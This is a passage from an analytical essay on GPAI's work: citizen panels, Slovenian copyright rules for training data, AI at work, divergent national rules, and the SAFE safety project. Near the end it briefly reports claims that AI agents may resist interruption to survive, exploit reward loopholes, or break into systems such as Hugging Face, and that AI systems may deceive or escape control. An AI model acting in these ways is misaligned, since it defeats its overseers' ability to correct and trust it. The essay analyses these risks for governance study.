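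The panel made seven recommendations. It wanted a global AI body that included citizens as well as experts and governments, and a British system of governance with citizens at its centre. It asked for training so that workers would not be left behind, and for the panel to continue. It also suggested an AI equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would let companies share information after something went wrong while protecting their intellectual property. The recorder would serve the same purpose as the traceability that The Future Society had recommended to Chatila's group in 2020.

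Tennison and Davies report that most members began with fear and became more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do, such as ChatGPT's inability to answer questions about that day's weather. The panel is good evidence that randomly chosen people can discuss AI policy sensibly after a few days' preparation. It is weaker evidence of what the public would recommend, since it had only 11 members and four days of taking part may have made them keener on public participation. Some of their reassurance also came from limits that AI has since overcome.

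Tennison and Davies think describing AI as new and complex discourages people from questioning it, and they point out that AI was already in phones and job application websites. This is a good reason to consult people about AI that already affects them. It helps less with Bengio's concern about systems with abilities nobody has yet experienced.

### Bogataj Jančič on training models with copyrighted text

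Maja Bogataj Jančič, a copyright lawyer who heads Slovenia's Open Data and Intellectual Property Institute, worries more about people being unable to use data. She works on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. *Text and Data Mining Copyright Exceptions Regulation in Central and Southeastern Europe*, which she wrote with Kunda and other colleagues, compares the rules in several countries. It came from a research network she leads.

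A 2019 EU directive allows text and data mining without the copyright holder's permission in two cases. Research organisations and institutions such as libraries may copy works and mine them for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Anyone may do so for other purposes unless the copyright holder opts out.

Bogataj Jančič and Purkart (2024) argue in *Text and Data Mining in the Slovenian Legal System* that Slovenia's version of these rules gives researchers a good legal basis for building generative AI. Researchers may digitise printed works and share the results of their analysis. If a technical lock prevents lawful mining, the copyright holder must provide access within 72 hours or risk a fine. The fine for a company is only €850 to €3,000, which is unlikely to worry a large publisher.

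They also criticise the Slovenian law for not stating that people have lawful access to material anyone can read online. The directive's preamble states this, and they expect legislators to correct the omission. In *Slovenian TDM exceptions and content available online*, Mitar describes a June 2024 complaint to the European Commission about the same omission.

The rules matter especially for languages with few speakers. PoVeJMo's *Collecting texts for the Slovenian Big Language Model* estimated that a Slovene model would need 40 billion words. The project asked people to contribute emails, essays and social media posts whose copyright they owned. Other contributors include the national library, the media company Dnevnik and the Slovenian Press Agency (University of Ljubljana, 2026).

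Even so, Vreš et al. (2026) judged it unfeasible to train the model, GaMS, from scratch. They adapted an existing model, Gemma 3, and added texts in Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian. If the developers had needed permission for every text, they would have had even less Slovene text.

Legal uncertainty can also stop researchers from using existing exceptions. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026), a study to which Bogataj Jančič contributed, drew on eight interviews with people from European projects. Most of the projects that relied on the mining exceptions chose to respect opt-outs, although they were research organisations. Some did so to protect their reputation, and others because companies would be able to use the finished models. One interviewee said that checking for opt-outs written in ordinary language would use up much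 of the computing budget.

### When authors have not consented

Both Data Governance co-chairs have worked with Creative Commons, a non-profit whose licences let authors share their work freely. Tennison has sat on its board, and Bogataj Jančič has represented it in Slovenia since 2004. But their ideas may lead to different answers when developers train AI on openly published text without asking the authors. For example, a translator might put a Slovene version of a short story on a public website, and a university might use it to train a model.

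Bogataj Jančič thinks the university does not need the translator's consent if it has lawful access, and that the translator cannot opt out of the research exception. The uncertainty about free online material might cause difficulties, but she notes that researchers may also use the copies of publications that Slovenian law requires publishers to deposit with libraries, including some archived web pages.

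Many authors object to such use. In *International challenges of authorship and copyright in the era of AI* (2025), DSKP's programme for a conference of Slovenian literary translators, Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained that AI companies had used millions of works without authors' knowledge, consent or compensation. The translator Barbara Pogačnik extended the criticism to models with Slovenian state funding. She argued that translators are losing their jobs to systems that have appropriated their knowledge.

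Bogataj Jančič's position has a serious difficulty. A university may train a model for a public purpose such as research, but if it publishes the model for anyone to use, a company can later benefit by using it to replace the translator.

Tennison's approach gives the translator more support, though not through individual consent. Tennison (2022) argued in a response to an essay on openness, summarised in *Weeknotes*, that openness is about working together and building creative communities, so people must look beyond licences. On that view, training on the translation is not necessarily fair just because anyone may read it. Letting each author opt out would not protect translators, because a model trained on their colleagues' work would still compete with them. Tennison's reasoning suggests that translators should negotiate as a group, and that Slovene speakers who would benefit from the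 model should also have a say.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe two projects that come close to this. For the Dutch model GPT-NL, data providers agreed terms as a group, and each receives a share of revenue based on how much data it contributed and how much of that data the developers used. Companies must pay to use the model. The developers avoided Wikipedia because its licence might have required them to release the model on the same terms. GPT-NL therefore gives data providers more control and income, but is less open than the Slovene model.

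In Slovenia, the developers of GaMS spent two years negotiating with the national library, which agreed in June 2026 to provide its digitised collection, including works still in copyright. In return, the developers must give the library the datasets they make from the collection, so that other researchers can use them. This is a promising compromise between Tennison's institutions and Bogataj Jančič's access to knowledge, because a public body sets conditions and keeps the benefits available to others. But a library does not represent translators, whose work could still be used without anyone asking them.

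The Data Governance group had this conflict on its agenda from the start. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) set out a plan to study technical, legal and institutional approaches, including data trusts and shared "data spaces". Consultants led by the University of Edinburgh recommended research into how intellectual property and privacy laws hinder data sharing across borders. They also recommended studying "data injustice", such as bias and environmental damage, and ways to redress it. One of their priorities was Indigenous peoples' rights over data about them, which they recognised might conflict with making data open. These proposals were for the group's own research and guidelines and did not commit governments to new data rights.

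### Harayama and Bauer on AI at work

Employees are often in the same position as the residents in Tennison's examples, because their employer chooses an AI system and they have to accept it. In *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on the future of work*, Harayama and Bauer said they wanted their group to find out how AI could "empower workers and increase productivity" and how employers could preserve job quality, inclusiveness, health and safety.

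Harayama and Bauer proposed studying "automated decision delegation", which means letting software make decisions that people used to make, such as who works which shift. They planned to examine how this affects workers' physical and mental health and whether people trust it. They also proposed work on bias and on how to maintain decent working conditions as firms use more AI.

They welcomed trade union members for their "complementary points of view and intense discussions". Yet only one of the group's 27 experts, Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation, was listed with a union. By 2022, 24 of the group's 36 members were scientists, five came from industry and three were union members.

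Harayama and Bauer's joint post is a research plan, so it shows which harms they thought worth investigating but not how likely they thought those harms were. It gives no sign that their views differed.

The group's main evidence was a catalogue of AI systems used in workplaces. Students interviewed companies and helped analyse the results. GPAI reported that the catalogue grew from 110 to almost 140 cases in 2022. Such cases can show how employers introduce AI and what problems follow, but not how common those problems are, because companies that agree to interviews may treat their workers better than others do.

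The AI for Fair Work project, led by Mark Graham of the Oxford Internet Institute, aimed to correct earlier discussions of AI ethics, which had sidelined workers. Its researchers interviewed 21 people in depth, held a focus group and surveyed 117 more people. They produced ten principles, with benchmarks for judging any workplace. The principles include making fair decisions, enhancing safety, avoiding inappropriate deployment and advancing workers' collective voice.

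The last two matter most for people who had no part in the decision, since workers need a way to argue that a system should not be introduced at all. But the researchers also consulted Uber and Microsoft, and tried to set meaningful standards that employers could implement. This consultation may make companies more willing to adopt the principles, but it also gives the researchers a reason to weaken the principles.

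Harayama and Bauer's successors had similar concerns. Matthias Peissner, who leads research on human-technology interaction at Bauer's institute, wrote with Uday Desai in 2022 that AI would bring "upheaval" to the workplace and that workers would need new skills. Desai led the group's "living laboratory", an online prototype where people could explore how AI might affect jobs in fields such as healthcare and firefighting. Lucía Velasco, a public policy specialist, was an expert in the group before becoming a co-chair.

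In a later brief on generative AI, GPAI's Future of Work experts complained that global discussions of AI governance had largely ignored work. Forecasts usually divide jobs into those AI will replace and those it will enhance. The experts pointed to the "Big Unknown", the many workers whose future depends on decisions governments and companies have yet to make. If they are right, these workers cannot learn what will happen to them from better forecasts alone, and it matters a great deal who takes part in the decisions.

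### Can participation bind powerful companies?

The main objection to participation is that it is slow and companies can ignore it. The Slovenian library agreement took two years, during which AI developers released many new models. The People's Panel took only four days, but its recommendations were not binding. The Fair Work principles are also voluntary, unless governments or unions can make employers adopt them.

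Tennison accepted in 2022 that collective decisions need "teeth". She asked for outside scrutiny, a right of appeal and redress for people harmed, and her 2024 proposals would put some of this into law. With Davies, she argued that most decisions about using AI are local, so schools, hospitals and workplaces can hold their own discussions without waiting for a national process. When organisations refuse to listen, unions and community groups can campaign or collect their own data to challenge official figures.

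This reply works best where people have some power over whoever is using the AI. A union can negotiate with an employer, and residents can vote out a council. Public pressure can sometimes influence larger companies too. Tennison cites a report that the navigation company TomTom was talking to the European Commission about changing its software to keep traffic off residential streets.

Local participation is much less useful against the developer of a general AI model in another country. Patients can persuade a hospital not to buy the model, but they cannot influence how the developer trains it or what data it uses. The People's Panel proposed a global body that includes citizens, but governments would have to create it and give it powers over companies.

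## Misinformation, social harm and slow governments: Joanna Shields and Inma Martinez

Governments would have to agree to create the global body that the People's Panel asked for, and both people who chaired the MEG thought governments were bad at acting together. Joanna Shields worried most about countries writing separate rules, while Inma Martinez, who succeeded her the month ChatGPT was released, worried more about how slowly governments moved.

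### Shields on separate rules

Shields, a former British minister for internet safety, wrote in the foreword to GPAI's 2022 annual report that governments and international bodies were racing to write principles and laws for AI, but that progress was uneven and the laws had begun to diverge. She added that "technology waits for no one". She concluded that "countries cannot afford to withdraw and make their own rules" and should take a common position.

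Shields did not specify what the common rules should contain. She wanted to stop people using AI to undermine freedom, human rights and equality, but named no particular system or kind of disaster. The report recommended that governments consider "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", which left open whether the rules should be binding. She also wanted GPAI to set standards and uphold accountability worldwide, an ambitious goal for a partnership whose members took on no legal obligations.

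Shields also complained about the member governments. She called it vital that they turn the experts' research into practical action. The report's main request was that governments adopt projects, by joining a project's steering group or helping to expand the project. Shields probably would not have said this in public if governments had already been doing it. She also asked them to trust the experts more and to bring in more countries from the Global South.

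Rules have since diverged further. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), a GPAI report that Martinez led and co-wrote, compares several governments' approaches. The EU had a binding law. Britain relied on existing regulators to apply five broad principles, and Japan relied mainly on guidelines that companies follow to protect their reputations. The US safety institute had no regulatory powers and needed companies to volunteer their models for testing.

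They feared that companies would end up giving access only to governments that could compel it. Voluntary testing already had gaps. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas before its release. For OpenAI's o1, the institutes tested only three, leaving out how well its safeguards worked without explaining why.

This supports Shields's argument as it applies to models that companies sell worldwide. The argument is weaker for uses such as policing, where countries may reasonably want different things and can learn from one another's mistakes. A rule that every government accepts will also often be weak. For example, the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries adopted in December 2023 is voluntary.

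By 2025 Shields was executive chair of the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which aims to help countries in the Global South build "sovereign" AI, meaning systems under their own control. She told GZERO Media (2025) that everyone in the world should share equally in the economic opportunities AI creates. She also warned that AI was amplifying online harm to children, and called for a universal "age signal" to make digital spaces safer. Her website summarises a House of Lords speech in which she discussed AI's growing importance in geopolitics.

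Sovereign AI is slightly at odds with speaking in one voice. A country can run its own models under common rules, but Cortés and colleagues warn that national models will put pressure on safety standards. They want to avoid "walled gardens" of AI that cannot be used safely outside the country that built it.

### Martinez on what generative AI changed

In her letter opening GPAI's annual report for 2023, Martinez wrote that traditional AI was still bringing progress but that advanced AI had greatly increased the harm. She listed algorithmic inequality, bias, disregard for different cultures' values, misinformation on a huge scale and damage to young people's mental health on social platforms. Most of these problems are older than ChatGPT, and the last has more to do with recommender systems than with chatbots. Her claim is most convincing for misinformation, because generative AI makes realistic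 fakes easy to produce.

That October she spoke in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), she named the risk to democracies as one of the main problems with generative AI.

In the 2023 letter, Martinez wrote that neither governments nor AI experts had a good image. She wrote that citizens blamed governments for reacting late to threats to human rights, democracy and vulnerable people, and blamed the AI community for building something that could put the world on "auto-destruction mode". She neither accepted nor rejected the accusation. She looked forward to an AI Academy that would raise public awareness, for which the report proposed five-minute YouTube videos, and her choice of this as the main remedy suggests that she did not expect AI to end the world.

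The 2025 report is much more pessimistic. Cortés and colleagues say the most advanced models present "grave challenges for humanity" over the next five to ten years. They mention unnamed researchers who forecast a "point of no return" around 2027 or 2028 unless developers change how they train models. They also urge governments to "challenge companies to stop their developments" of AI agents, although the heading of that recommendation mentions only more monitoring. Martinez was one of six authors, so the wording may not be hers, but she led the work and it would be surprising if she disagreed with one of its eight recommendations.

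One of their reasons for fearing agents is weak. They argue that developers have modelled AI on human intelligence, which is biological and seeks to survive, so agents carry "a DNA of survival at all costs" and may resist interruption. But a program can imitate human reasoning without having a drive that evolution produced. Bengio has a better argument for a similar worry, based on how developers train models. An addendum of September 2025 also makes a more convincing case, warning that agents with badly specified rewards may "exploit loopholes", which is roughly what the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were doing.

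Cortés and colleagues think competition between states makes all this worse. The United States and China both treat advanced AI as a strategic asset, and they expect safety to suffer as the two countries race. They thought the new US administration might condone unsafe development "in the name of unbound capitalism". They also discuss autonomous weapons and escalation in war, although GPAI's terms had ruled out work on defence. They could be this frank because member governments did not have to approve the report, which carries a notice that it does not reflect those governments' positions.

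The addendum predicts that models will evolve "faster than governments can produce any solution" based on regulation or principles. If so, it seems hopeless to ask the same governments to stop the development of agents. Cortés and colleagues do not propose licensing of the kind Bengio wants, but it would avoid this problem, because a government can make developers wait for permission even if it cannot write rules for each new model.

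Their advice on social media is inconsistent. One passage calls for governments to hold platforms accountable or force them to close where abuse and misinformation occur. A little later, the report warns against censorship and recommends only that platforms be made to clarify their rules for removing posts and suspending accounts. The inconsistency is probably due to the report having several authors. Brazil has tried the tougher approach. Its Supreme Court suspended X in 2024 for failing to comply with court orders and lifted the ban only after imposing fines. Some critics see the Brazilian courts' measures as a threat to free speech.

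### Soulié-Fogelman and Liew on small firms

Martinez had joined GPAI in 2021 through the Innovation and Commercialization group, which worried that small firms were using too little AI. Its recommendations are the best, though indirect, evidence of how its co-chairs, Françoise Soulié-Fogelman and Laurence Liew, weighed regulation against adoption. In 2022 the group asked governments for programmes to help small firms adopt AI. It also wanted tools to guide them through foreign regulations, and research into how regulation affects innovation. The group did not oppose regulation, but treated it as a burden to measure and help firms manage. This is unsurprising, since 19 of the 42 experts counted in the *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2025) came from industry. The group also built an online portal, tested in France, Germany, Poland and Singapore, where small firms could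 find suitable AI products and local suppliers. Cortés and colleagues attribute slow adoption mainly to high costs, a lack of expertise, reluctance to share data with AI companies and employees' fear for their jobs. If they are right, lighter regulation alone would not help small firms much.

### The Town Hall and the Montreal workshop

Martinez's first task as chair came from the US government, which wanted a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to existing problems. In January 2023 she proposed a "Town Hall", a format she took from start-ups, where officials could question the experts directly. The group thought governments were too slow, but its own meeting took four months to arrange and was held on 15 May. Officials asked about gaps in regulation, threats to democracy, copyright and who would be liable for harm. The experts suggested giving scientists and developers the resources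 to build AI responsibly, as a complement to commercial development.

Later that week, the leaders of the G7 met in Japan and agreed on the Hiroshima process, a joint effort to deal with generative AI. They asked GPAI to contribute practical projects. In Kyoto, Martinez said the experts had found they were "already working on absolutely all of the points" the G7 raised. But in her letter, published a month later, she said they already had projects on "some of them", which is more plausible. She also wrote that the experts had spotted the rise of generative models in 2022. The annual report for that year supports this claim. It lists the effects of foundation models, the large models behind generative AI, among the priorities for future work.

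On 25 and 26 September, 80 people from 18 countries attended an "innovation workshop" in Montreal. Martinez wanted to find out whether governments meant the same thing by risk, and whether a European country faced the same risks as one in the Americas. Teams of officials and experts chose the most important problems, proposed as many solutions as they could, and then selected the best to present on the second day. They produced 44 proposals. The organisers cancelled a session on climate change because too few people were interested, although climate was one of GPAI's four official priorities.

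Participants rated the workshop 9 out of 10 on average, but its value depended on whether governments acted on its ideas. GPAI included five of the workshop's project ideas in its 2024 plan. One project would have audited whether AI developers followed safety codes of conduct, which might have helped governments check companies' promises. But the basic funding from Canada and France did not cover these projects, so each needed a government to adopt it. Shields had complained about the same problem a year earlier.

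### What became of SAFE

The Town Hall also led to the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project, GPAI's first to span all four working groups. According to *SAFE Project*, an account by NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts GPAI's Tokyo centre, the experts planned to identify existing work on AI safety, assess how effective it was, and then present solutions to governments.

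GPAI included SAFE in the plan it agreed in December 2023, but work began only after the Tokyo centre opened in July 2024. Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, another GPAI expert, led the project. The centre invited about 400 experts to apply and selected 18. NICT's *Report on the SAFE Project Plenary Meeting* (2024) records that Yuko Harayama, the centre's secretary general and the former Future of Work co-chair, opened the first full meeting in October. The project ended that December.

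Martinez ran the work on the technical safety and data governance of large language models, which led to the report by Cortés and colleagues. The OECD's page for the *GPAI SAFE project report* (2025) is dated 2 September, more than two years after the Town Hall.

Hodes ran the work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) describes its main product, a public database that links risks to possible solutions and to the organisations working on them. The risks include deception by AI systems and loss of control. The report begins with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 58 per cent of whom saw at least a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter,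 helped pay for the work. Martinez steered SAFE as a whole but did not write this report, so its emphasis on extinction is not evidence of her views.

The database should help officials find out who is working on a problem, but it mostly completes the first of the three steps. Hodes and Corruble set out to identify risks that lack adequate solutions, which is easier than establishing whether the existing solutions work. The addendum to the other report proposed continuing SAFE informally. NICT says only that the Tokyo centre would start a new project on generative AI in 2025.

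### Did GPAI change any laws?

Martinez wrote in 2023 that GPAI's ideas had been included in "Executive Orders and AI directives". The best evidence concerns a project on detecting AI-generated content, whose authors included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand. They argued that reliable detection was realistic if the law made AI companies support it. A company could put a hidden watermark in everything its model produces. It could also keep a private log of the output, which a detector could search for a suspicious text.

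According to Cortés and colleagues, this work was discussed at a US Senate hearing where Bengio and Russell testified. They also say that the experts' conversations with EU policymakers led to additions to the EU's AI Act, especially Article 50(2). That provision requires providers of generative AI to mark output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial.

The article closely resembles GPAI's proposal, so some influence is plausible. But Knott also co-wrote the report containing the claim, and there is no independent confirmation. Labelling AI content was a popular idea in 2023, so the EU could have got it elsewhere.

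The claim about executive orders is weaker, because a discussion at a Senate hearing does not show that the president's staff used the work. Cortés and colleagues do not repeat the claim in their account of the project's influence, although Martinez led their report.

Some of GPAI's member governments thought it had too little effect. In Kyoto, Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who co-chaired the Steering Committee with Martinez, said that one of GPAI's challenges was getting its message to the rest of the world. Kavita Bhatia, an Indian official, wanted wider adoption of its work from the previous four years. As members, both countries had little reason to exaggerate GPAI's failings. Martinez told the same audience that GPAI's mandate to produce "real actionable solutions that go beyond policy" set it apart, but its most plausible success is a paragraph in an EU law.
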